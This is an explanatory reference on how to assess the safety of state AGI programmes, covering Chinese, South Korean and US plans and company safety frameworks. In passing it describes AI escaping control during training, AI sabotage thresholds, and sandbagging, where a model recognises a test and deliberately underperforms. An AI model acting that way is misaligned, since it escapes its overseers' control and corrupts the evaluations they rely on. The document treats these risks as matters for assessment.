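# Assessing the safety of government-backed AGI programmes

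## What a state AGI programme is and what a safety assessment has to show

In a state AGI programme, a government directs, owns or mainly funds an effort to build general-purpose AI at the frontier of capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) observed in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that private companies have done most of the building so far, with little government oversight. Governments are now taking a larger part. South Korea, for example, plans to invest 4.7 trillion won of equity in a frontier model project from 2027, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*.

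The evidence for judging whether such a programme is safe is very uneven. Some of it is a company's safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them, and a system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards published with a model. These documents may flatter the company, but a reader can compare them with each other and with the model. For a national plan, the evidence may be one sentence saying that the country will pursue general intelligence safely, and a reader has nothing to compare with it.

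That gap in paperwork does not make the government's programme the more dangerous one. An assessment can find that a programme is acceptably safe, that it is unsafe, or that outsiders cannot tell. A government's silence supports only the third finding, though people readily take it for guilt in a government they distrust and for discretion in one they trust.

### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ, which matters when reading an official target. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives a definition that is easier to test, an AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, scored on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10%. The systems of 2025 fell short of that standard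 because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains, it requires parity across all ten abilities, and those systems combined wide knowledge with poor long-term memory. Google researchers prefer to measure degrees of progress rather than set a single threshold, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on an earlier scheme of levels that treats intelligence as continuous and many-sided.

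If a government makes AGI its goal without defining it, nobody can therefore tell whether it has reached that goal. The label is also a poor guide to danger. A system can fail the well-educated-adult test on memory and still be far better than most people at finding software vulnerabilities, so an assessor has to examine specific abilities, whatever the plan calls the system.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Because that level rises as the technology improves, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no threshold of size or computing power. Some state programmes whose stated goal is general intelligence may be training models well below the frontier, in which case much of what a frontier company tests for will not yet apply to them.

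Safety frameworks usually take the form of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a level of dangerous ability called a capability threshold, the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, if a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the framework might require keeping it from the public until safeguards against that use have passed a test.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety-case rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may not proceed until it has made the argument, whereas a framework lets the developer continue until a test gives cause to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea from older industries such as nuclear power, where the US regulator requires a reactor design to show that a large core meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years.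 She concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, and concludes that a project that followed the rule would probably have to pause. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that a safety case has to cover a system's whole life, while much of the earlier writing on AI concentrated on deployment.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, before or without public release. Companies often deploy a model internally on the way to releasing a product, but a state programme may never release anything, so its only deployment would be internal. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how internal versions tend to differ from public ones. Developers may give their own staff a "helpful-only" model, built to comply with any request, and let it run code and launch training runs. Current rules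 require little disclosure about internal deployment because most duties begin when a developer releases a system to outsiders. However, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that in most of the cases it examined, "deploy" could be read to cover more than public release, though it also found hardly any governance of internal use in practice.

### The harms in view

Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, for instance to develop a weapon or attack a computer network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Both can occur before release. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that developers can misuse a model they have just trained, and that a sufficiently powerful system might escape control during training.

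The theft of model weights, the numerical parameters a model acquires in training, is a separate matter. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that private developers may need government help to stop determined states from stealing their weights.

The remaining harm is abuse of power by the people in charge, who might use a very capable system against political rivals or the public. The research group Forethought, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, compares a more centralised project with regulated private enterprise. It finds that government involvement could improve security, but centralisation could lead to concentrated and abused power. Because the programme's own leaders are the possible threat, an assessment cannot count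 a safeguard they can switch off as protection against them.

### Four degrees of state involvement

State control over AI comes in many forms short of ownership. *Soft Nationalization* separates total nationalisation, in which a government takes full ownership and control, from a wide set of levers that steer private developers without it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a US national project that could centralise all domestic frontier work, champion one developer, or take some softer form. An assessor can more usefully sort programmes into four degrees of access, based on what outsiders can read about them and who may inspect them.

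At the lowest degree, a plan sets AGI as a goal, perhaps with a date and a budget, but there may be no developer or model. The available documents are the plan itself, spending papers and speeches, and a parliament or a journalist can ask officials what they mean by them. Nobody can test anything, and the lack of a safety framework shows little, since there may be nothing yet for it to govern.

At the next degree of involvement, the state funds a developer or buys from it. Mint's *From India to China* gives the examples of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer with more than $1.4 billion in state-backed funding, and Humain, a Saudi company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End*, states that supply public computing power may ask for shares in return. The developer is still a company, so the laws that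 bind companies still normally apply to it, and it publishes whatever framework and system cards it would have published anyway. Public money adds documents such as the call for bids, the contract and the shareholders' agreement. A government that cares about safety can write conditions into these documents, but it can also keep them confidential. Regulators and spending auditors can examine the developer, although the regulator's own government may hold shares in it.

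A state-founded institute has a charter, a public budget and a board that a ministry may appoint. If it works like a university, it will publish research papers. It has less commercial reason than a company to publish a system card, because it may have no customers or investors to reassure. Laws written for firms that put products on the market may not cover it. Its usual supervisor is the ministry that founded it, which wants it to succeed. If the institute releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, outsiders can test them without its cooperation.

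The highest degree of state involvement is a single project under direct government control. Hastings-Woodhouse studies this case for the United States, where an advisory commission to Congress has already called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. She notes that the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel firms to accept defence contracts and direct scarce supplies, might give a president most of the effect of nationalisation without changing who owns the companies. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, but the possibility is reason enough to classify a programme by who can order the developer to release a model, withhold it or hand it over, rather than by who owns the developer.

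A state may well classify the documents of its AGI project, so that only people it has cleared can inspect them. A project shared by several governments would come under more scrutiny. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, and predicts that it would be less prone to misuse because several governments would share the decisions. Nobody has built such an institution, so the prediction is untested, but the mechanism is plausible because each partner would have a reason to check the others.

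The degree of government involvement matters because developers write safety documents mostly when someone demands them. Customers want to know what they are buying, investors want to know their exposure, and regulators can impose penalties. As a government takes over these roles, it can get the information it wants privately, and the demand for public safety documents weakens.

### The commitment, the organisation and the model

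"Is the programme safe?" combines questions about three things: the programme's written commitment, the organisation that must keep it, and the model. The questions about the commitment are what the programme has promised, how precisely, and with what exceptions. Those about the organisation concern its staff, budget and chain of command. Those about the model concern its abilities and tendencies, which don't depend on what anyone has written about it.

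Suppose a national institute publishes a rule as strict as any in the industry: before any use of a new model, a team will test whether it can help to make a biological weapon, and a bad result will stop the work. The team consists of two people without laboratory experience, who report to the official responsible for meeting the launch date and have no power to stop anything. Later, an outside group tests the public version of the model and finds that it refuses every question about pathogens. Those refusals may come from a filter that the institute added for the public, while its own staff use a version without one. They are therefore not evidence that the institute can carry out its rule, and they don't show how its next model will behave.

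A careful organisation may have published nothing, and a model with alarming abilities may be very well secured.

The commitment, the organisation and the model each need different evidence. Assessors can judge the commitment by reading it. For the organisation, they need budgets, reporting lines, records of past decisions and testimony from people who have worked there. For the model, they need tests, but these can mislead because a model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The World Internet Conference proposes three levels of verification: review of commitments and compliance records, checks on the behaviour of models and systems, and technical methods such as hardware that attests to what is running on it. These levels cover the commitment and the model fairly well, but they cover the organisation mostly through its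 compliance records. The organisation may have written those records itself, so they are weak evidence for assessing a state programme.

### Evidence levels

A safety measure can exist only on paper. The World Internet Conference faced this problem when it reviewed how prepared 24 countries were to govern non-military uses of frontier AI. It did not count adopting a rule as implementing it, and asked for records of action. More than half of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and standards work, but only five had them for controlling risk at deployment.

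The scale below applies the same caution to single measures. It is this reference's own; no regulator or standards body has adopted it.

| Level | Meaning | Applied to a promise to test for help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 0, absent | The assessor can see where the measure ought to be, and it is missing | The full testing policy is public and contains no such test |
| 1, stated | The programme has said that it does this or will do it | The policy promises the test |
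| 2, shown to be in use | Records show the measure at work | A system card gives the model version, the method and the result |
| 3, independently checked | A body outside the programme's reach has confirmed it | An outside body ran or repeated the test and published what it found |
| Unknown | The assessor cannot see the place where the evidence would be | The testing policy is secret, or nobody outside knows whether there is one |

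A company scores 2 if its framework promises a test and its latest system card describes that test in detail. If the company reports only that "extensive testing" took place, it scores 1, because it has claimed to keep the promise without describing the test.

To reach grade 3, the company needs an independent check by a body that neither the programme nor its political superiors can dismiss or silence. An audit does not necessarily qualify, because an organisation can audit itself. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, may well qualify when it examines a private company. But the measure stays at 2 when the institute examines its own government's programme and the minister who runs that programme can replace the institute's director or withhold its report. If an independent body finds that nobody ran the test, the grade drops back to 1, and the assessment records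 the broken promise as a finding against the programme.

The national plan with one sentence about safety should be graded "unknown" on biological weapons. The sentence does not mention them, so it does not earn a 1, but the programme may test for this risk in secret, so a 0 would also be wrong unless the government has published its whole testing policy. The World Internet Conference's method shows why "unknown" needs a separate entry. Its reviewers recorded "No" wherever they found no evidence in their listed sources, then had to warn in an appendix that an arrangement may exist even where they found no evidence of it. Countries also differ in how much they publish, so a country can get a "No" for secrecy as well as for neglect.

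A grade measures how well the evidence supports a claim, but not whether the test that produced the evidence is any good. Hastings-Woodhouse complains that many existing tests look for abilities far below those needed to cause a catastrophe. She wants "limit evals" that would show whether a model could guide an amateur through the whole process of designing and deploying a biological weapon. A programme could run an easy test faithfully, invite outsiders to confirm the result, and earn a grade of 3. Assessors should therefore record what the model had to do in the test alongside the grade.

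## Finding out what a government has set out to build

Before grading a programme's safety measures, an assessor has to establish that the programme exists. A headline saying that a country has made AGI a national goal is often based on one sentence in a long plan, which the journalist read in translation. A funded laboratory may be working towards that goal to a deadline, or nobody may be working on it.

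### Five questions to ask of a target

Assessors start with the original text of a government's plan because summaries shift the emphasis. For example, MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that China's new five-year plan pledged "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. The Chinese government's official text, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, promises those measures for an open-ended list of technologies that includes integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and biomanufacturing. AI may belong on that list, but it is not named there. The plan uses the same adjective for AI in a passage about new university courses.

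Translation comes next. If a key term has two accepted English equivalents, the assessor should try both and see whether the conclusion changes.

An assessor can then ask five questions about the target. When does the government mean to reach it? How much money has the government set aside, and has a legislature approved the sum? Which body is responsible for reaching the target? What computing power will that body have? What would count as success?

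A programme's target date shows when officials will come under pressure to cut testing short. Auditors can follow its budget. An assessor can ask the director and staff of the responsible body for a testing policy. The body's computing power limits how capable a model it can train, and large data centres are hard to hide. The programme's definition of success shows which abilities the developers will work towards, and so which dangers to test for first.

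Suppose a science ministry announces that a named national laboratory will train a model by the end of 2029, and that the model must match a well-educated adult on a published test. The ministry also says that parliament has approved the money and that 50,000 chips are reserved for the work. An assessor can ask the laboratory who runs its safety tests, ask the auditors what it has spent, and watch for a model around the end of 2029. If another ministry announces that it will "explore paths to AGI", nothing it does could break that promise, because the statement would be true whether the ministry was spending nothing or paying for a secret laboratory.

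Most real targets fall between these two, and counting the answers is a poor way to rank them. The money and the responsible body matter most for a safety assessment, because nobody can build a frontier model without funding and assessors need someone to question about it.

### One Chinese term, two English ones

A forum post from 2026, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, shows how a translation can change a person's understanding of a government's plan. Its author called the news concerning. A reader replied that the Chinese phrase might be better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and the author answered that this "certainly changes things".

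In the Chinese phrase 通用人工智能, the last four characters mean "artificial intelligence" and 通用 means "general" or "for common use". According to GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translators choose between "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence" depending on the context. The choice matters because any chatbot that can translate, summarise and write code is already general-purpose AI. A government that promotes general-purpose AI may only want better versions of current products.

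Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used "general purpose AI" rather than "AGI" in their English version of Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview with a well-known Chinese AI scientist. They explain in a note that Chinese writers usually use the original term to mean a broadly capable AI, whereas "AGI" implies one that resembles human cognition.

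Two of CSET's own analysts disagree. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They added that Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese phrase for the same concept. This history is weak evidence of what an official means by the phrase twenty years later, because its meaning may have changed. The bracketed "AGI" is better evidence, at least for the documents that include it.

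State media have tried to explain the term, but its meaning is still unclear. In 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to developing 通用人工智能. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* took this to be the first use of "AGI" in a statement attributed to Xi Jinping. The party newspaper *People's Daily* then published an article contrasting the term with specialised AI, which can do only set tasks. A sceptic in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate over whether China is racing to AGI, takes the article as proof that the leadership meant systems that can do several tasks. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, reads it the same way. But the passage Chan quotes also calls general AI "strong AI" and says it reasons from one case to another in a human-like way, which is close to the usual idea of AGI.

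Sometimes the surrounding text makes the meaning clear. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article in the Chinese military's official newspaper, Rong and Hu (2025) spelled out the Chinese phrase once and then switched to the English letters "AGI". They also asked whether people could supervise a system more intelligent than themselves, a question that would make little sense if they meant a chatbot for factories. Where a document has no such clues, the assessor should record both readings.

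### China's documents from 2017 to 2026

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its national AI plan in July 2017. The disputed phrase appears under big data in a box of research topics. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates it as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", although the Chinese term means "mathematical models", not "data models". Chan translates it as AGI mathematical models. Grammatically, the phrase could also mean "general-purpose mathematical models for AI", which would not refer to general intelligence.

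On any of these readings, the State Council listed a topic for theorists and did not set a goal of building anything. Elsewhere in the plan, it set precise targets. China's core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, by which time the country should be the world's primary centre of AI innovation.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) has a much stronger claim to be pursuing AGI. According to the World Robot Conference's brochure on the institute, *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards general AI", 2026), Song-Chun Zhu, the scientist in Yuan's interview, returned to China in September 2020 to found and direct it. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, lists BIGAI's backers as the Beijing city government and the national ministries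 of science and education. BIGAI's task is basic research on agents with the core cognitive abilities of a person. In 2023 it set up a state key laboratory with Peking University, with Zhu as director, and in 2024 it presented Tong Tong, an agent in the form of a little girl.

Zhu told Yuan that a general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, find for itself what needs doing in a scene, and make decisions from its own values instead of being driven by data. He designed the Tong Test to measure success by this definition, and modelled it on developmental tests for infants.

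That defines success more fully than any Chinese government document does, but the institute's founder wrote both the goal and the test for it. He also rejects the belief that general AI comes from ever more data and computing power, and favours what he calls "small data, big tasks". BIGAI could therefore meet its own standard without training a system that a frontier company would see as a competitor. An assessor should still look closely at BIGAI, because a system that picks its own tasks and acts on its own values is the kind that worries people who fear loss of control, even if its abilities are modest.

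In May 2023 the city of Beijing published measures to promote 通用人工智能, which Johnson calls the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. By his account, city officials planned to pool computing power across several cloud providers, open up training datasets, pay for research on large models, build platforms for evaluating them, and explore "new paths" to 通用人工智能 through robotics and brain-inspired systems. Chan thinks almost everything in the measures would appear in an ordinary AI policy. He is right about most of the list, but the clause about new paths is an exception because it concerns a research direction that businesses would have little reason to pay for.

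The term then spread to other provinces. Johnson describes an Anhui action plan for 2023 to 2025 and a national competition there for "general AI" applications, with more than 300 teams and provincial subsidies for winners who moved to Anhui. He counts this as AGI policy, but the organisers seem more likely to have meant general-purpose AI, since the teams were looking for business uses.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a city-wide programme of "embodied" AI, meaning systems that learn from sensors and machines in the physical world. It presents the programme as a route to AGI that does not depend on large language models, and as a pilot for the whole country. The programme is also meant to speed up scientific work, improve production and help the state supervise social activity. A city that wanted only those practical uses would install much the same equipment,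 so the installations are weak evidence of an AGI goal. An assessor would need the city's own research targets, or evidence of a body whose job is to turn what the machines learn into a general system.

In August 2025 China's State Council issued its opinions on "AI+", an initiative to bring AI into industry, public services and daily life. The English text, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), sets targets that anyone can check. Use of new-generation smart devices and AI agents is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China is to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035. The text also covers more efficient training, new model architectures and very large computing clusters, all of which an AGI project would need. Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in the initiative.

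China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The mention is in chapter 12, in a section on models and algorithms. After encouraging work on multimodal models, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, the government undertakes to "探索通用人工智能发展路径" ("explore development paths for general artificial intelligence"). The passage gives no date, budget, responsible body or definition of the term.

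The wording closely follows Beijing's 2023 measures, in which city officials promised to explore new paths to AGI. It therefore probably means something similar, namely support for research into several routes, some of them very different from large language models. "Explore" is also a mild verb, which the drafters use elsewhere for trying out spring and autumn holidays in schools.

The plan sets exact targets for national research spending, which is to grow by more than 7% a year, carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output, which are to fall by 17%, and life expectancy, which is to reach 80. It is less definite about computing power, committing only to study the case for very large AI clusters, and it does not tie those clusters to general intelligence.

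Specialists disagreed about the meaning of even this one clause. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society took the phrase to mean artificial general intelligence, while the writer Johanna Costigan read it as "general-purpose" AI. Costigan also noted that the government's annual work report for 2026 does not mention AGI. She concluded that officials regard AGI as worth exploring over several years but not as urgent, a conclusion that holds under either translation.

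### Whether AGI is central to Chinese policy

Johnson argues that AGI is a top priority for the Chinese leadership. He says Chinese leaders treat frontier research and wide adoption as two parts of one strategy. In his view, adoption brings money and political legitimacy, and frontier research gives the state control over general models. If he is right, a target for AI adoption does not count as evidence against an AGI goal. He also cites a 2018 speech in which Xi urged scientists to venture into AI's uncharted zones, and the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025.

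The documents don't fully support Johnson's claim about priorities. He says that the AI+ opinions wrote AGI-linked targets into national planning, but their numerical targets are for the use of devices and agents. He acknowledges that Xi did not use the term "AGI" in 2018. Helen Toner of CSET observed in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's message to the Politburo that the official summary of the 2025 session mentions neither AGI nor generative AI. Johnson also cites the Alibaba chief executive's statement that AGI is a certainty, but this is evidence about Alibaba rather than the government.

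Most other analysts think China's policy is to spread AI through the economy. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* (2025) calls the AI+ opinions China's most comprehensive blueprint yet for developing and deploying AI. Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI* sums up the planners' approach as self-reliance, diffusion and "a lot of hype". AEI's *China's AI Strategy* cites an account of China's 2024 parliamentary session, according to which most delegates saw AGI as distant from the country's economic reality, although some had cheered for an AGI "moonshot" a year earlier. In April 2026, after the five-year plan had appeared, Chan still told a US House committee that achieving AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal.

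Chan names three things that would change his mind. If China were racing, he argues, it would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could, take over its companies' data centres to create a central pool of computing power, and stop its developers from releasing open models. When he wrote, in February 2026, it was doing none of these. It was rationing chip imports to protect its own chip industry, and its national computing network was a long-term project to make better use of scattered data centres. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan, also described the network as a way to get more from existing hardware.

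The evidence on open models has since become less clear. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, but press reports indicated that officials were considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

These indicators are good at detecting a hurried national race but would miss a slow or secret one. A government that expected AGI in fifteen years might well limit chip imports now to have its own factories by then. It could also let companies publish their models while a military laboratory kept its own models secret. A new restriction on open models would not be clear evidence of a race either, since a government might impose one for fear of misuse.

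The documents that put a national plan into practice would provide better evidence. The Chongqing municipal government's AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), repeats the AI+ target of 90% adoption by 2030 and sets a goal of 250 billion yuan for the core industry. In opinions on manufacturing that CSET translated, officials also set a numerical target for models, aiming to apply three to five general-purpose large models in depth across the sector. If AGI becomes a working goal, similar documents should begin to assign it to a ministry or laboratory, with money, reserved computing power and a test. If several years of budgets and local plans pass without any of that, the phrase in the five-year plan probably referred to a modest line of research.

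The defence sector is harder to judge. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a centrally directed AGI effort, but the translator of Rong and Hu's article notes that he acknowledged he could not see into the defence sector. Rong and Hu teach at the Chinese military's highest academy, and they wanted officers to prepare for an enemy's surprise attack with AGI. The translator found no visible follow-up to the article. The article shows that senior military thinkers take AGI seriously, but they could do so without having a project of their own.

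The public record shows a large Chinese programme to spread AI, a clause about exploring paths to general AI, and at least one state-founded institute that openly pursues it. Nothing in the documents amounts to a single national AGI project, but outsiders cannot rule out a classified one.

### South Korea's budget request

South Korea's government has included 4.7 trillion won of equity for its plan, about $3.5 billion, in its budget request for 2027. The constitution requires the National Assembly to decide on the budget thirty days before the financial year begins, which means by 2 December. The sum is only a proposal until the Assembly votes, so an assessor should check in December what the Assembly has cut or attached conditions to.

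Choosing equity over a grant also changes a ministry's incentives. A ministry that gives a grant can stop having an interest in the developer when the project ends, whereas a shareholder gains when the developer grows more valuable and loses money when a safety test delays a product.

An assessor should take a programme's definition of success from its funding documents, not from ministers' remarks about AGI. A minister may call the project a road to AGI to win votes for it, while the budget papers commit the money to a frontier model. These goals differ because a developer reaches the frontier by keeping up with its best competitors. It could do that without building AGI, or fall behind in a year when a foreign company announces that it has built AGI. If the funding conditions include AGI, the developer has to work towards it. If only speeches mention AGI, the assessor should describe the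 programme as a state-funded frontier model and leave the AGI target unconfirmed.

### The American proposal and the Genesis Mission

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called on Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, which it defined as systems that at least equal people in all cognitive domains. The Commission cannot create or fund such a programme itself. Its recommendation is good evidence that influential advisers wanted a state project. Analysts abroad who cite it as proof that the United States has one make the same mistake as those who infer a Chinese AGI project from half a sentence.

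The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is meant to speed up scientific discovery, and AGI is not among its goals. The order puts the Department of Energy in charge of an AI platform for science that uses the national laboratories' supercomputers and data, and it sets deadlines. The mission could easily be mistaken for Congress's or the president's answer to the Commission, because the order compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

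An assessor should still watch what the department builds, because that determines whether this is a state AGI programme. General-purpose research agents at the frontier would make it one, even if the stated goal did not change, whereas a model that only predicts the properties of materials would not.

### Where the category ends

Governments have long funded AI research, and most of that funding falls outside this kind of assessment. The UK's state-backed AI research lab is a borderline case. If its researchers study methods and publish them for others to use, it is a research funder, and ordinary rules on research ethics and security are adequate. It would become a state AGI programme if it began to train general-purpose models near the frontier. An assessor can tell which it is doing from its computing allocation, because work on methods needs far less computing than a frontier training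 run.

Humain, a Saudi company, has ample state money and close ties to the country's rulers, but a large part of its business is in data centres, and a government can own a data centre without building a frontier model in it. Assessors should count Humain as a government-backed AGI programme for the general-purpose models it trains itself. When it rents chips to a foreign developer, they should assess that developer's safety measures and record that the Saudi state controls the building and the power supply.

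The table gives the answers to the five questions for each of the main cases. "Unclear" means that answering the question requires another document, such as an investment contract or an institute's accounts.

| Case | Date | Money | Responsible body | Computing power | Definition of success | Degree of state involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: AGI clause in the 15th Five-Year Plan | None; the plan runs to 2030 | None | None | Separate clause on studying large clusters | None | Target in a plan |
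| China: AI+ opinions | 2027, 2030 and 2035 | More public funding, no sum for AGI | Ministries and provinces | National network and large clusters | Adoption above 70%, then 90% | No AGI goal |
| Beijing's measures of 2023 | Tied to a plan for 2023–2025 | Research funding, sum unclear | City government | Pooled across cloud providers | Unclear | Target in a plan, with funding for developers |
| BIGAI | Founded in 2020; deadline unclear | State backing, sum unclear | The institute, under Zhu | Unclear | Zhu's three criteria and the Tong Test | State-founded institute |
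| South Korea: frontier model project | Starts in 2027 | 4.7 trillion won requested | Government as shareholder; developer unclear | Unclear | Unclear | State-funded developer |
| United States: Commission's proposal | None | Left to Congress | Left to Congress | Unclear | At least human level in all cognitive domains | Proposal for a direct state project |
| United States: Genesis Mission | Deadlines for the platform | Unclear | Department of Energy | National laboratories' supercomputers | Faster scientific discovery | Direct state project without an AGI goal |

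## What company safety frameworks promise and how the promises have held

An assessor who knows what a government is building still needs a standard to judge it by, and companies have written most of the standards available. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests models, compares twelve published frameworks. Most come from US firms, but Naver of South Korea and G42, an Abu Dhabi company close to the emirate's rulers, have each written one. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind matter most here because these companies build some of the most capable models. Events in 2026 also publicly tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises several times.

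### The parts of a framework

Company frameworks differ in the risks they cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research, but it has no threshold for cyberattacks. An assessor who used only Anthropic's list would have no threshold for a model whose main danger was hacking, so combining the lists is safer.

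Anthropic sets two capability thresholds for weapons. A system reaches the lower one if it significantly helps someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it lets a well-funded team develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise identifies the capability levels at which a model would pose severe risks without further safeguards.

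Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard such thresholds are to define. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If better chips and algorithms normally multiply effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the speed would multiply it by 81. Anthropic rewrote the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

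Developers then have to test for these abilities, and their promises about when and how they will do so have become looser. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It extended the interval to six months in 2024. The current policy requires a "Risk Report" every three to six months, and Anthropic states that it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is honest about the state of the science, but outsiders therefore cannot know beforehand what result would count as a failure. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes checks during research, use by its own staff, and release, with a safety review required before a model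 moves to the next stage.

The safeguards vary with the threshold. For its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, access controls for vetted users who need exemptions, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic's table of thresholds lists its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, and the stricter measures are mostly recommendations. For a model that can automate research, for example, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting round its usage rules. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if other companies do not.

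The companies themselves decide whether to proceed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, judge whether the risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They need approval from both bodies only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals impose similar risks anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that company's framework, found the new section on governance thin and the company still reliant on its own judgement.

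Internal governance is supposed to catch decisions that break the rules. Anthropic's staff can flag a suspected breach anonymously and choose between at least two recipients, one of whom does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance saw the full Risk Report. Now at least 200 employees do, a change Anthropic attributes to the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

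Anthropic publishes a redacted Risk Report and promises to disclose every redaction and to try to justify each one briefly. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed. This would be the most important clause for a state programme to copy, because it applies even if the model is never released.

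Outside review is the weakest part. Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits information a safety researcher would need, or if the Trust asks for one. The rules for choosing reviewers are good, because neither the organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. According to its *Frontier Safety*, Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company to decide.

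### From threshold to consequence: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, called Critical, is the fullest public example of a framework in use. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

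On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company has broadly deployed.

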